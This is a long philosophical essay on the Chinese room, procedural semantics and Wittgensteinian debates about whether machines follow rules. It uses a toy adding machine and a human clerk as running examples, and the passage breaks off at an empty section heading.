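Searle says that programs have syntax but no semantics. According to *Boden's Reply*, a set of teaching notes from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, Boden denies that programs are purely formal, because every program is procedural. It takes in information and makes things happen that depend on it. Boden thinks any correct description of this must credit the program with at least some semantic content.

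Rapaport's notion of internal meaning is similar, but Boden goes further by comparing programs with ordinary language. She cites computational psychologists' view that words and sentences are like small programs, because they set off mental activity in somebody who knows the language. Knowing the word "cat" involves connections between the word and cats, and also between the word and many procedures for interpreting it, most of which we can't observe in ourselves. A computer that has never had contact with a cat can still have the connections to procedures. It would then literally have a small part of the understanding that people have.

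Aaron Sloman, a philosopher who worked on artificial intelligence, argued in the 1980s that instructions and other symbols in a computer have some meaning for the machine, however limited. Memory addresses make this easiest to see. Cell 5 of the toy machine is a real object, and the processor uses the pattern 0101 to get at it. If a symbol inside a computer refers to anything, this one plausibly refers to cell 5. (Sloman and Croucher were also among the first to suggest, in 1980, that a running program might create a mind distinct from whatever runs it.)

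Searle doesn't have to dispute any of these facts. He accepts that a running program has the power to produce the system's next state, but unlike Boden, he doesn't see the beginnings of meaning in that power.

It is also unclear on Boden's account which consequences matter. Müller points out that a use of the word "gold" has many causal relations, yet "gold" doesn't refer to jewellers' shops or chemistry textbooks. Likewise, 0010 in the instruction register switches on the adder, but it also draws current and slightly warms the chip. An engineer has an obvious reason to treat the adding as its meaning and ignore the warmth, but that reason belongs to the engineer. (Searle later argued that computation itself depends on an observer.) Boden could reply that the rest of the machine depends on the adding too, since the total goes on to cell 6. That seems fair, and it would give 0010 a meaning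 that doesn't depend entirely on what the engineer has in mind, though that meaning would still concern only the machine.

### Fodor's objection

The theory behind Boden's comparison is called *procedural semantics*. In *Procedural Semantics*, the philosopher Patrick Suppes says that the meaning of a word or utterance, at the finest level of detail, is a procedure or a collection of procedures. For him, the meaning of "red" is the procedure he uses to apply the word in a given context. Another version of the theory drew on programming and compared understanding a sentence to compiling it and then executing the result.

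Jerry Fodor attacked the theory in *Tom Swift and His Procedural Grandmother* (1978). Dennett (1991), in *Granny's Campaign for Safe Science*, describes Fodor's target as AI in general and procedural semantics in particular. Fodor objected that compiling a sentence into machine code doesn't explain what the sentence is about. The result is only a translation, and we can ask what the code refers to just as we could with the original sentence.

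The toy machine's compiler produces the same bits whether the line is about prices or weights, so the machine code can't account for the difference between the two lines. The code may refer to cells 4, 5 and 6, as Sloman might say, but then it isn't about prices or weights.

Suppes's version handles "red" better, because a person applies the word partly by looking at things. But the connection with red things then comes from the eyes and the surroundings, and a procedure that only rearranged symbols wouldn't have it. Fodor was still asking in 1994, in a passage that Müller quotes, how a process that merely turns one symbol into another could guarantee that symbols have the causal relations to the world that their meanings depend on.

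Fodor had believed since the 1970s that thinking is computation, so his objection is not a defence of Searle. He could accept that the mind runs something like a program and still deny that the program explains what thoughts are about. The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird defended procedural semantics against him in 1978, and Fodor responded with *In reply to Philip Johnson-Laird* (1979).

In *The "Fodor"-FODOR fallacy bites back*, Yorick Wilks asks whether Fodor has anything better to offer. In a later dispute over dictionaries for computers, Fodor and Ernest Lepore had claimed that the meaning of "dog" is DOG, where the capitals supposedly stand for what the word denotes. Wilks translates this into German, leaving DOG as it is, and observes that a German speaker would learn nothing from it. Translating "the meaning of 'dog' is a domestic canine animal" would help much more. Wilks concludes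 that meaning is best thought of as other words. He admits this is circular but denies that the circularity is vicious.

Wilks argues persuasively that DOG is empty as a dictionary entry. But the longer definition helps the German because he already knows what animals are. If the people outside Searle's room gave the man a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, he would look up one set of shapes and find another. Wilks also holds that whole structures of representations relate to the world, even if individual words don't. This may be right, but he still has to explain where that relation comes from, and Fodor's complaint was that compiling doesn't provide it.

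### English rules about Chinese characters

Boden is right that the man in the room understands his instructions, so his work with the rulebook isn't a counterexample to the comprehension premise. He reads each English rule, understands which act it requires, and acts on that understanding. The processor and the drilled man are better counterexamples, because they respond to a program without anyone having to read it. The room's response to the Chinese slip asking for the sum might also be a counterexample, if the systems reply is wrong and nothing in the room understands the slip.

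However, understanding the rules doesn't give the man any understanding of Chinese. The rule "if you see this character, hand out that one" is about the characters, just as "'Paris' has five letters" is about a word and not a city. To understand the rule, he has to know the English words and recognise the two shapes. On Boden's account, the man can do his job without the word "restaurant", so he could understand every sentence in the rulebook without knowing what a restaurant is, although the stories are about restaurants. A longer rulebook would cover more characters, but only their shapes and what to do with them.

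The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Boden among those who have endorsed some version of the robot reply, which gives the computer a body with cameras and limbs so it can connect its symbols with things. On that view, the robot would understand Chinese, but the man in its head wouldn't need to. Boden doesn't offer the man's English as evidence that he understands Chinese.

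## Whether machines follow rules or only conform to them

The program in the toy machine guides the processor, but following a rule also requires being able to use it to recognize a mistake. If a colleague questions the clerk's total of 115, the clerk looks at the right-hand column, sees that 8 and 7 make 15, and says he should have carried the 1. If a worn-out gate makes the toy machine store 124 in cell 6 instead of the correct total, 125, the machine halts just as it would have otherwise.

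Many philosophers influenced by Wittgenstein think this difference settles whether machines follow rules. They hold that rule-following is *normative*, meaning that it involves a standard of correctness that the follower herself can use. According to the neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker, a follower can justify a step by citing the rule, notice a mistake and correct it by the rule, criticise people who depart from the rule, and explain it if asked. The clerk needn't do any of this while he adds, but he must be able to, and he must belong to a practice in which people do such things.

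### Practice and custom

The emphasis on practice comes from Wittgenstein. In the *Philosophical Investigations* he says that a person goes by a signpost only if there is a regular use of signposts, and he denies that there could have been only one occasion on which one person followed a rule. He then imagines two people from a tribe without games who sit at a chessboard and make the moves of a game. We would probably say they were playing chess. He asks what right we would have to say they were playing a game if they instead yelled and stamped their feet in a pattern that someone with the right key could translate into the same moves. Under the translation, the stamping conforms to the rules of chess, but nothing in the tribe's life makes one stamp legal and another illegal.

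Wittgenstein also asked whether a calculating machine really calculates, a question Shanker (2002) discusses at length in *Wittgenstein's Remarks on the Foundations of AI*. Imagine that a calculating machine came into existence by accident, and that an animal walks over its keys and it produces the product of 25 and 20. Wittgenstein answers that mathematical signs must also have a use outside mathematics. Somebody who owns 25 shares at $20 each says that she has $500 invested, and she can justify this by citing the multiplication. Without such uses, Shanker says, "25 × 20 = 500" would only be an interesting pattern, like a motif on wallpaper.

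Wittgenstein also imagined people who find calculating machines in nature and can't open their cases. They use the machines to make predictions, much as we use calculation, but to them, using the machines is experimenting. If one of these machines displayed 124 for 68 and 57, they might be surprised, but they would have no reason to call it a mistake.

Bennett and Hacker, as quoted in the philosophy blog post *Do Computers Compute? Do Calculators Calculate?* (2022), conclude that "the computer calculates" means only that the computer goes through the processes needed to produce "the results of a calculation without any calculation". Hacker accordingly puts "calculate" in quotation marks when he applies it to computers in *Men, Minds and Machines* (1990).

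The example of the accidental machine doesn't quite establish this. Ordinary calculators aren't accidents, and people often use their results outside mathematics, as when a payroll program's totals become wages. So an ordinary calculator meets the condition that the accidental one fails. Bennett and Hacker can answer that people, not the program, give the totals this use, but then their argument depends on what a machine can do with a standard of correctness and no longer on the example of the animal on the keys.

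### Turing's human computer

Turing's 1936 analysis seems to support the opposite view, because it describes a human calculator in much the same way that an engineer describes a machine. The person, whom Turing calls the "computer", works on paper divided into squares. The few squares he observes at any moment and his "state of mind" together determine what he does next. In each simple operation, he changes at most one symbol or shifts his attention to nearby squares, and he may also change his state of mind. Turing then describes a machine with one internal configuration for each of the person's states of mind.

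Turing's argument requires a finite number of symbols and states of mind. If there were infinitely many symbols, some would differ so little that the computer would confuse them. The philosopher Juliet Floyd adds in *"Surveyability" in Hilbert, Wittgenstein and Turing* (2023) that a command nobody could take in wouldn't ordinarily count as one. Turing also said the computer could do without a state of mind by stopping after each step and leaving a written note on how to continue. This fits Dresner's view in *Turing on Computation, Memory and Behavior* that different people can share the memory in Turing's argument.

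The man drilled to add Chinese numerals was nearly one of Turing's human computers, with the counter as his state of mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, a human being can carry out such a program without insight, intuition or ingenuity. But a person who works without insight can still have a standard of correctness. In 1950 Turing described the human computer as following fixed rules from a book, with "no authority to deviate from them in any detail". A person without that authority can still deviate, and is then at fault. The toy machine cannot be at fault in this way, because the idea of authority no more applies to it than to a stone.

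Wittgenstein later wrote of Turing's machines, "These machines are humans who calculate." Shanker observes that one would have expected the reverse, that Turing's humans are really machines, since Turing had described human calculation mechanically. He explains the remark using Wittgenstein's passages on the accidental calculator. In Shanker's reading, Wittgenstein did not dispute Turing's mathematics, but thought Turing had misdescribed it by writing as though a mechanical process could itself be calculation. Shanker admits that this takes some liberty with the texts, in which Wittgenstein never says outright that he is attacking Turing's thesis.

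Shanker also says, as he had in *Wittgenstein versus Turing on the Nature of Church's Thesis* (1987), that Turing took his 1936 results to entail that the mind is a machine. Proudfoot and Copeland, in *Turing, Wittgenstein and the Science of the Mind*, reply that the results do not entail this and that there is no reason to think Turing believed they did. Turing's 1936 paper proves that there are sequences of digits that no Turing machine can produce, so it is an open, empirical question whether a Turing machine could produce a brain's behaviour. If they are right, Wittgenstein, as Shanker reads him, attacked an inference that Turing never made, but this does not affect the claim about calculation and correctness.

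Floyd (2019), in *Teaching and Learning with Wittgenstein and Turing*, finds no hostility in the remark. She thinks Turing's machine is what Wittgenstein called a language-game, a simplified model of something people do with words, here a person calculating step by step without thinking. She connects the remark with a passage in the *Investigations* that Wittgenstein first drafted after discussions with Turing and their friend Alister Watson in 1937. There he says we are tempted to think that a machine already contains all its future movements, as if its parts could never bend or break. On Floyd's reading, Wittgenstein credits Turing for the model and warns others against misusing it.

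The warning applies to the toy machine. When we say its adder *must* produce 125, we are relying on the circuit diagram as a statement of what should happen, but the actual adder may produce 124 tomorrow. Floyd says we shift the "must" from ourselves onto the machine.

Lupacchini (2026), in *Wittgenstein, Turing, and the Intelligence of Games*, stresses what Wittgenstein and Turing had in common. She cites the logician Robin Gandy, who noted that Turing's analysis doesn't refer to calculating machines and that his abstract machines resulted from analysing human calculation. She concludes that Turing machines calculate as humans do.

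Floyd and Lupacchini make a good case that Turing and Wittgenstein were closer than Shanker allows, but it doesn't follow that a device built on Turing's model calculates. The analysis shows that the device can reach the same results as a person through matching steps. Lupacchini herself reports Wittgenstein's view that if two people kept getting different results and couldn't come to an understanding, they would no longer be calculating. He had in mind agreement among people who can accept or reject one another's results. Two adders that kept producing different totals couldn't do this, so a person would have to resolve the difference.

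### A card that says "do what you do"

After his remark about humans who calculate, Wittgenstein described a game in which the rules lead a player to an order that makes no sense. One can play it with numbered cards, each of which gives a rule for writing a row of digits:

- Card 1 says to write 7 in every place.
- Card 2 says to write 1 in the odd places and 0 in the even places.
- Card 3 says to square the number of the place and write the last digit.
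- Cards 4 to 9 give other rules of this kind.
- Card 10 says to write, in each place, whatever the card with that number tells you to write there.

A player who has drawn card 10 has no trouble at first. He writes 7 in the first place, following card 1, then 0 in the second, from card 2, and 9 in the third, from card 3. In the tenth place he has to follow card 10 itself, but the instruction on card 10 is to write whatever card 10 instructs him to write. In Lupacchini's words, "the game jams". Wittgenstein said that the rule had been "Do the same as..." and had now become "Do the same as you are doing".

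The instruction on card 10 is to write the digit that card 10 prescribes, so the player complies whether he writes 4, 5 or any other digit. He can't make a mistake, because the card rules nothing out. If the instruction were instead to write a different digit from the one that card 10 prescribes, every digit would be wrong.

Turing's 1936 paper contains a case similar to this card. As Livingston describes it in *Wittgenstein, Turing, and the 'Finitude' of Language*, Turing supposes for the sake of argument that a machine can determine from other machines' coded descriptions whether they ever halt. When it reaches its own description, it has to carry out its procedure on itself, which includes carrying out that procedure on itself, so it never finishes. Turing concludes that no such machine is possible.

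A computer that played the card game would look up card 10, be sent back to card 10, and repeat this until somebody stopped it. Every instruction that the processor fetched would be definite, such as "copy this cell" or "go back four cells", and the processor would execute each one without error, although the game contained nothing for it to execute at that point. The programmer could add a check that stops the program and displays "no digit specified" when the same card comes up twice for the same place. This check would detect repetition, which is a matter of form, and it would work just as well if the programmer had never wondered what was wrong with the card. The player can explain that the card is faulty because no digit would count as a mistake.

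### Machines that correct their errors

The check for repetitions suggests a reply to Bennett and Hacker, since machines can detect and correct many kinds of error. Suppose an engineer gives the toy machine three adders and a circuit that passes on whichever total at least two of them produce. If one adder has a worn gate and produces 124, the circuit passes on the 125 produced by the other two, and the machine stores it. The machine can also light a lamp to signal the fault.

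This machine corrects errors by majority vote, without checking the total against the rule. If all three adders had the same fault, they would all produce 124 and the error would remain. A better design would store the carrying rule in memory as a table, check each finished sum against it column by column, and replace any digit that didn't match. It would then use a representation of the rule to correct the total, which is close to what the clerk did when he found the missing 1. This reply therefore addresses the normative view, and it meets one of Bennett and Hacker's demands, at least within a narrow range.

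A machine's ability to correct its answers against a stored table doesn't show that the standard of correctness belongs to the machine. If a bit in the table flips, the machine will change right answers to wrong ones. A clerk may also misremember the rule, but if a colleague shows him his mistake, he will revise the rule as well as the total, because he was trying to add and not just to agree with his memory. The engineer can protect the table with a further check, and that check with another. Each check makes the machine more reliable, but it is still the engineer who knows what the machine is supposed to do.

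Whether a machine can follow rules depends partly on whether rule-following requires a community, which Wittgenstein's followers dispute. Malcolm, in *Wittgenstein on Language and Rules*, holds that the idea of a rule presupposes a community whose agreement in action fixes what the rule means. He complains that Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker, who wrote a commentary on the *Investigations*, attach too little importance to this. If Malcolm is right, a machine on its own can't follow rules, however many checks it contains. But if a solitary being who corrected himself would be following rules, it is less obvious why a solitary machine that corrected itself would not be.

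A different reply appeals to design. A calculator that displays 124 has malfunctioned, even if nobody is in the room, because its makers designed it to add. *Do Computers Compute? Do Calculators Calculate?* grants that a device has broken down only if there is something it now fails to do, but leaves open whether this is what its makers designed it for, what we use it for, or something it had in itself.

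A machine's design does supply a standard for its output, but so does a tin opener's, and nobody thinks a blunt tin opener has broken a rule. Such a standard doesn't need a designer either. A heart that misses beats is malfunctioning, but hearts don't follow rules about beating. The appeal to design or function therefore explains how a machine's output can be right or wrong, which Bennett and Hacker never denied, but it doesn't answer their question of whether the machine can use that standard itself. Boghossian's example of the roulette player was a warning against moving from the first point to the second.

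### Infants, animals and the strictness of the test

A three-year-old may count five apples correctly without being able to justify counting each apple only once, and a dog that sits on command can't explain why it sits. If following a rule requires being able to justify and explain one's actions, then young children and animals don't follow rules. Some people conclude that this requirement is too strict.

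Philosophers who hold the normative view can accept the result. Wittgenstein thought that teaching a language begins with training, not explanation, so a child learning to count is still joining the practice. That seems reasonable, since she will soon say "I missed one" and start again, and it would be odd to insist on an exact day when she began to follow the rule. Adults who can't state the rules of their own grammar are a harder case. The test has to count someone as following a rule even if they can only say "that sounds wrong" and correct the mistake.

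A two-year-old understands "give me the red one" long before she can explain the instruction or justify her choice. If she understands the request without following a rule, then showing that a machine follows no rules wouldn't show that it understands nothing.

Hauser, in *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?*, generalises the complaint about strict tests. He argues that calculating is thinking and that his pocket calculator, Cal, calculates, so Cal thinks. He says any standard that excludes Cal either excludes people as well or is impossible to verify in anyone but oneself. The normative standard looks like an exception, since the clerk meets it and his colleague can verify this by asking about the carry. But it excludes Cal only if Cal does not calculate, and Hauser thinks Cal obviously does. The word "calculate" is probably ambiguous here, as "execute" was. If it means producing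 sums reliably, Cal calculates, but then it is far from obvious that calculating is thinking.

### Proudfoot on robots

Diane Proudfoot looks outside the machine for the difference between following a rule and conforming to it. In their joint paper, she and Copeland use an example from the start of the *Investigations*, in which a shopkeeper receives a request for five red apples. He opens the drawer marked "apples", finds "red" on a colour chart, and counts up to five, taking out an apple of that colour for each number. If two people both do exactly this, then on Wittgenstein's account one may be following the rules for these words while the other merely acts in accordance with them, and only the follower understands the request. The follower lives in a society that has the custom, learned it from people who told her what was right and wrong, and judges her own and other people's actions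 in the same way.

Proudfoot's *Robots and Rule-following* (2004) applies Wittgenstein's view of rule-following to machines. She calls the view *externalist* because it makes the capacity to think depend on history and surroundings as well as behaviour. Similarly, a perfect copy of a coin is a forgery if it didn't come from the mint. A robot might make all the movements of Wittgenstein's shopkeeper without following a rule, because it has the wrong history and no place in the practice. Proudfoot concludes that most, and perhaps all, future robots and "artificially intelligent" computers will not use language, possess concepts or reason. She means this as an objection to building an artificial thinker, not to building high-performance information systems.

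Her view has a clear advantage over a list of abilities that rule-followers have. Engineers can add those abilities to a machine one at a time, as they added the table of carries, but they cannot give a new robot a past.

The appeal to the past also raises a problem. Suppose a freak accident this morning produced an exact duplicate of the clerk. The duplicate can explain carrying, find the missing 1 and teach the rule to a trainee, but nobody ever taught him anything. Proudfoot's view seems to imply that he follows no rules, at least for now. We accept a result like this for coins because a coin's origin determines whether it is genuine. But whether somebody can tell a correct sum from an incorrect one appears to depend on what he can do today, and it is hard to see what the duplicate lacks.

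Machines might also be able to have a suitable history. In 1948 Turing described networks of simple units, connected largely at random, that a trainer could organise by interfering with them, and in 1950 he wrote of a "child machine" that could be rewarded and punished. Proudfoot and Copeland say that a Wittgensteinian would regard such talk as make-believe, like children's talk of dolls thinking. That may be so, but the objection then rests on Wittgenstein's further claim that only human beings and what resembles them can think, rather than on the machine's lack of training. If that claim is enough to rule out thinking machines, their history and surroundings hardly matter.

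### Searle on syntax and observers

Searle took the syntax of programs for granted in the Chinese room argument, but in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) he argues that being a computer is not a physical feature of anything. A wire has a certain voltage whatever anyone thinks, but it carries a 1 only because somebody treats that voltage as a 1. Searle calls such features *observer-relative*. Being a banknote is another example, since a piece of paper is a banknote only because people treat it as one. On his view, a machine on its own has no symbols for rules to apply to, so it behaves only *as if* it followed rules, much as water running downhill behaves as if it were looking for the easiest way down.

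Which function the toy machine computes depends on how an observer reads its voltages. Suppose low voltage counts as 1 and high voltage as 0, the reverse of the usual convention. The same voltages that represented 68 and 57 now represent 187 and 198, and the result changes from 125 to 130. On this reading, the circuit adds the two numbers plus 1 and drops the carry from the leftmost bit.

The psychiatrist Awais Aftab answered Bennett and Hacker by saying that a computer embodies a mathematical relationship whatever place it has in human lives. The post *Do Computers Compute? Do Calculators Calculate?* uses a simpler case against him: when a calculator shows that 1 + 2 = 3, how do we know that it isn't really working out 2 + 4 = 6, with the symbol we read as 1 standing for 2? Rescorla (2007) makes the underlying point about Turing machines. They operate on strings of marks, which are not numbers,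 so it makes sense to say that a machine computes a function of numbers only once somebody has specified a notation.

This seems right about numbers, but Searle's argument is weaker when he extends it to syntax. An engineer may decide to call every voltage above a certain level "high", but the gates would still produce the same output for slightly different high voltages if everyone forgot the convention. The grouping of voltages into two kinds is therefore in the circuit, and we supply only the names "0" and "1". The reply to Searle's wall applies here too, because changing a bit of the program changes what the machine does. Proudfoot and Copeland accept that it is hard to say exactly what implementing an algorithm requires, given that a planet orbiting a star surely doesn't implement one, but they think whether a brain does is still an empirical question.

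If these replies succeed, the toy machine runs a program whether or not anyone observes it, which supports the claim that the program guides it. Running a program doesn't make the machine a rule-follower in Bennett and Hacker's sense, because a process can have a definite syntax even if nothing in it could recognise 124 as a mistake. Searle exempts people from his argument because he thinks our thoughts have their content without anyone assigning it. But Kripke's sceptic would ask what fact about the clerk gives the clerk's thoughts their content.

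## Why understanding cannot be required at every step

Unlike the toy machine, the clerk can use the rule for addition to find his own mistakes. But he must be able to follow some instructions without first understanding them, because if he had to understand each one before following it, he could never begin.

Suppose he adds 68 and 57 by columns while a colleague keeps asking which instruction he is consulting:

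- For the whole sum, he consults the method he learned at school. He starts on the right, adds the digits in each column, writes down the units and carries any ten.
- For 8 and 7, he may consult a simpler method, which is to count on seven places from 8.
- For the first of those places, he says "nine". Here he isn't consulting anything, since he learned the number words by reciting them in order.
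- For writing the 5 of 15, he may once have followed a teacher's directions on how to form the figure. For moving the pencil, he never followed any.

Most adults stop consulting instructions much sooner than this, because "8 and 7" simply makes them think of 15.

The clerk also has to apply each instruction to the case in front of him. "Carry any ten" is no use to him unless he can tell that 15 contains a ten. If he needed a rule for telling that, he would have to apply that rule too. The general argument has three premises:

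1. A person can execute an instruction only after understanding it.
2. To understand an instruction is to apply a further rule, or an interpretation, that specifies what it asks for.
3. To apply a rule is to execute an instruction.

Together, the premises imply that before the clerk does anything, he must do something else, and so on without end. People do finish sums, so at least one premise is false. The first premise is the comprehension premise applied to every step, with the added claim that understanding comes before the step.

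### The Tortoise's notebook

Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), told the best-known story about such a regress. Carroll, who wrote the *Alice* books, was also a logician. His Tortoise accepts two statements from the first proof in Euclid's geometry:

- (A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.

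The Tortoise doesn't yet accept the conclusion (Z), that the two sides are equal to each other, and challenges Achilles to force it, by logic, to accept Z. Achilles asks it to accept (C), that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise agrees and has him write this in his notebook. But somebody could accept A, B and C and still not see that Z follows, so Achilles needs (D), that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. When the narrator returns some months later, Achilles has written down about a thousand steps, and the Tortoise tells him to expect several million more.

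A trainee could treat the clerk in the same way. He accepts that when a column comes to more than nine, one carries a ten, and that this column comes to 15, but he just sits and waits. The clerk tells him that when the condition of a rule holds, one should do what the rule prescribes. The trainee accepts that too, writes it down, and keeps waiting. He needs to act on what he has already accepted rather than accept another sentence.

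In Carroll's story, every new statement in the notebook repeats all the earlier ones, so the statements keep getting longer. The extra acts of understanding therefore cannot become quicker and quicker so that infinitely many fit into a moment, the way a runner covers infinitely many ever-shorter distances in a finite time. Carroll introduces this pattern at the start of the story, where the Tortoise describes a race-course on which each distance is longer than the one before.

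Carroll drew no moral from the story. Logicians had responded immediately to his barbershop paradox of 1894, but Abeles and Moktefi (2017), in their introduction to *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, report that nobody replied to this later piece in his lifetime. The story is about accepting a conclusion, not executing an instruction, but the two problems are closely related. The toy machine avoids both because its cycle of fetching and executing isn't itself an item in memory that something else would have to fetch.

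### Ryle's chef

In *The Concept of Mind*, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1949) used a regress argument against what he called the "intellectualist legend", the view that anyone who acts intelligently first considers a suitable rule or proposition and then puts it into practice. On this view, a chef would have to recite the recipe to himself before he could cook from it.

Ryle's first objection is that people do many things intelligently without being able to state any rule for them. A witty man can't give the recipe for his jokes, and people argued intelligently before Aristotle wrote down rules for reasoning. A defender of the legend could answer that they consulted the rules too quickly to notice, or knew them without being able to put them into words, so Ryle relies more on his second objection, which is a regress. One can consider a rule intelligently or stupidly. If doing anything intelligently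 required considering a rule first, then considering that rule intelligently would require considering another, and so on without end.

He finds difficulty both in choosing a rule and in applying it. A man about to swim out to a drowning person knows thousands of maxims, including cooking recipes, and has to think of a relevant one. The clerk has to think of carrying and not of long division. Applying the rule is also difficult because a general rule can't mention every detail of the situation, and a soldier doesn't become a shrewd general merely by agreeing with Clausewitz's principles of strategy.

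The clerk still differs from a machine. Ryle says a well-regulated clock keeps good time and a well-drilled circus seal performs its tricks flawlessly, but we don't call either intelligent, because they meet standards without applying them. A careful person is ready to notice and correct his lapses. For Ryle, this readiness is part of how he acts, not a separate act of thinking beforehand. A boy who does his sum aloud or on paper is thinking just as much as a boy who does it in his head.

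Ryle's argument depends on the legend's claim that the prior consideration must itself be intelligent. Someone could hold instead that the right rule comes to mind, and the clerk applies it, automatically. This would stop the regress, but only by conceding Ryle's point that something the clerk does to reach the total isn't the product of prior understanding.

### Wittgenstein on grasping a rule

Wittgenstein rejects the second premise. Section 201 of the *Philosophical Investigations* begins with a paradox. If an interpretation has to connect a rule with an action, no rule can determine what to do, because any action agrees with the rule under some interpretation. If the clerk's trainee asks what "carry" means, the clerk can say "put a 1 at the top of the next column". The trainee may then ask which column is next and which end is the top, and each explanation satisfies him only until he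 thinks of another way to take it.

Wittgenstein says that this rests on a misunderstanding. He proposes to use "interpretation" only for replacing one expression of a rule with another, as the clerk did. There must then be "a way of grasping a rule which is *not* an *interpretation*". We see this grasp in what people call following the rule or going against it in actual cases. On his view, the clerk does understand the rule, and shows this by carrying the 1.

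People sometimes interpret instructions, as the clerk may when asked to add pounds to dollars. But Wittgenstein points out in section 213 that even if a doubt was possible in certain circumstances, it doesn't follow that anybody had it. The regress arises only if every instruction has to be interpreted, even when nobody is in doubt.

When a colleague asks the clerk why he does each thing, the clerk soon runs out of reasons. Wittgenstein compares this to digging down to bedrock, where the spade turns, and says he is then inclined to answer, "This is simply what I do." In section 219 he writes that he does not choose when he obeys a rule, and adds, "I obey the rule *blindly*." He means that he acts without choosing, although the word could suggest that he doesn't know what he is doing. When someone frightening orders a person to continue a series, that person acts quickly and with complete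 certainty, untroubled by his lack of reasons.

According to *The Paradox in PU § 201*, Wittgenstein had long opposed the idea that an act of interpretation must come between an expression and its use. Elek Lane disagrees with such readings in *Resolution in §201 of the Philosophical Investigations*. Lane thinks the section undermines itself, so nobody should take Wittgenstein to be opposing any definite theory of rules. If Lane is right, opponents of the second premise can't cite section 201 as Wittgenstein's rejection of it, but they can still use the example of the trainee, which doesn't depend on what Wittgenstein intended.

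### Boghossian's dilemma

A defender of the legend could still say that the clerk *intends* to carry whenever a column passes nine, and acts on that intention. The British philosopher Crispin Wright once defended this natural account of rule-following. Boghossian calls it the Intention View and argues that it, too, leads to a regress.

His example is again the person who answers every email on receipt. Suppose she has a general intention to do so. That intention isn't about any particular email, so to act on it she has to think, however fleetingly, that she has just received this email, and infer that she should answer it. But inferring is itself following a rule, roughly "from 'if C, do A' and C, conclude 'do A'". On the Intention View, following that rule means having another general intention, which she can act on only by making another inference.

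Boghossian sets out the problem as five claims that can't all be true:

1. People can follow rules.
2. To follow a rule is to act on one's acceptance of it.
3. To accept a rule is to be in a state, such as an intention, that has the rule as its content.
4. To act on such a state, one has to infer what the rule calls for in the circumstances.
5. To infer is to follow a rule.

He compares this with Carroll's story but thinks his own problem is more basic. He takes Carroll to be asking how we can justify a rule of inference, whereas he asks how anybody can follow one at all, even a bad one.

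Boghossian also rejects the obvious response, which is to give up the third claim. On that response, accepting the rule about carrying might just be a disposition to carry, and a disposition needs no inference to produce its effect. A fragile glass, for example, breaks without inferring that it should. Boghossian objects that people are also disposed to make mistakes, and that they are not disposed to do anything with numbers too long for them to take in. (Both points come from Kripke, who used them to ask which rule a person has been following.) Boghossian adds that the clerk's acceptance of the rule explains his disposition to carry. Since nothing explains itself, the acceptance and the disposition can't be the same thing.

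If the clerk's acceptance of a rule represents what the rule requires, he needs an inference to apply it, and the regress begins. If his acceptance is only a disposition, it doesn't seem to be acceptance of a rule. Boghossian doesn't think we can escape this dilemma by denying that people follow rules, because we would have reached that conclusion by deductive inference, which he thinks involves following rules.

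Boghossian argues that it doesn't help to move the inference from the clerk's conscious thinking to some part of his brain. A brain state that represents the rule also needs an inference to apply it, while one that doesn't represent the rule is again a disposition. Wright (2012), in his comments on Boghossian, largely agrees, at least about reasoning as something a person does and can be aware of doing.

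But the toy machine is a counterexample to the fourth claim, if that claim is meant to cover states below the level of the person. The pattern 0010 represents an operation, but the processor responds to it without inferring which operation that is. Boghossian could answer that the response is therefore only a disposition of the circuits, and that a worn-out gate would give the machine a disposition to produce 124. That objection is fair, but it raises the question of which rule the machine embodies, not of how the machine can start executing instructions.

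John Broome (2012), also commenting on Boghossian, shows how the person's case might end in a similar way. Somebody who reasons from "if it rains, the match is off" may do a little reasoning to work out which part is the condition, and that would require following some lower-level rule. But if rule-following is to explain what reasoning is, some rule-following must eventually involve no reasoning.

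### Wright on rules without reasons

By 2007, Wright had come to a view close to Boghossian's conclusion. *Rule-Following Without Reasons* (Wright 2007) begins with a case in which a person works out what a rule allows. A chess player knows the conditions under which she may castle, a move involving the king and a rook. She sees that the position meets them and concludes that she may castle now. Wright calls this the *modus ponens* model, after the form of argument that goes from "if P, then Q" and P to Q. The clerk's reasoning fits this model when he concludes that he must carry because 15 is more than nine.

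On this model, the rule for calling something "red" would be "if a thing is such-and-such, it is correct to call it 'red'". Only "red" could replace "such-and-such", so a person would need the concept of red before she could apply the rule that is supposed to govern it. In chess, by contrast, somebody who has never heard of castling can still see that the squares between the king and the rook are empty.

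The clerk can say that an 8 is two loops, one on top of the other, and perhaps he can describe a loop, but he soon reaches a point where, as with "red", he has only the concept he is trying to apply. Wright concludes that all rule-following involves basic steps like this, which no earlier judgement about the rule supports. He takes this to be what Wittgenstein means by "blindly". Whether a step is blind in this sense does not depend on its speed, since a good chess player may castle in an instant and still have reasons she could give.

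Wright thinks that basic steps remain rational in some respects. Only a rational creature could take them, other people can assess them as right or wrong, and the person who takes them is willing to accept correction. But she has no prior knowledge to guide her. In these cases, he writes, "The knowledge *is* the competence."

Wright's argument assumes that, for a wide class of concepts, having the concept consists in being able to use the word. He admits that many philosophers of mind no longer feel bound to accept this view. Someone who thinks that concepts come before words could say that the clerk had the concept of a loop before he learned the term. But Wright notes that the problem then arises again for concepts, because a person can't always apply one concept on the basis of thoughts that use others.

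### Understanding without a further step

John McDowell tried to keep reasons at the bottom level. In *Mind and World* (1994), as Wright describes it, he holds that experience already has conceptual content. On this view, the clerk sees *that the shape is an eight*, and this experience directly gives him a reason to treat it as one. He needs no rule to get from the experience to the judgement.

Wright thinks that anyone who wants experience to supply reasons for basic judgements must accept that experience contains concepts, but he isn't satisfied with this view. Critics complain that it seems to leave out the experience of infants and animals, and that nobody has a principled account of which concepts experience can contain. Presumably, for example, nobody just sees that something is a Geiger counter. Wright himself worries that the concepts in an experience would have to apply themselves,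 without anyone judging that they applied.

Boghossian tentatively suggests that we could instead give up the fourth of his five claims. A general rule would then be the clerk's reason for carrying without any inference from the rule to the case, and we would have to accept that this relation has no further explanation. He says it isn't obvious that we can make sense of this.

Both proposals avoid the regress because they make understanding part of each step rather than something the clerk must have beforehand. By itself, the regress refutes only the view that each step needs a prior act of understanding. But those who say that understanding is part of each step still have to explain why the step *requires* it, given that the man drilled to add Chinese numerals makes the same steps after learning only which sign to put down.

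### The little man and the shop foreman

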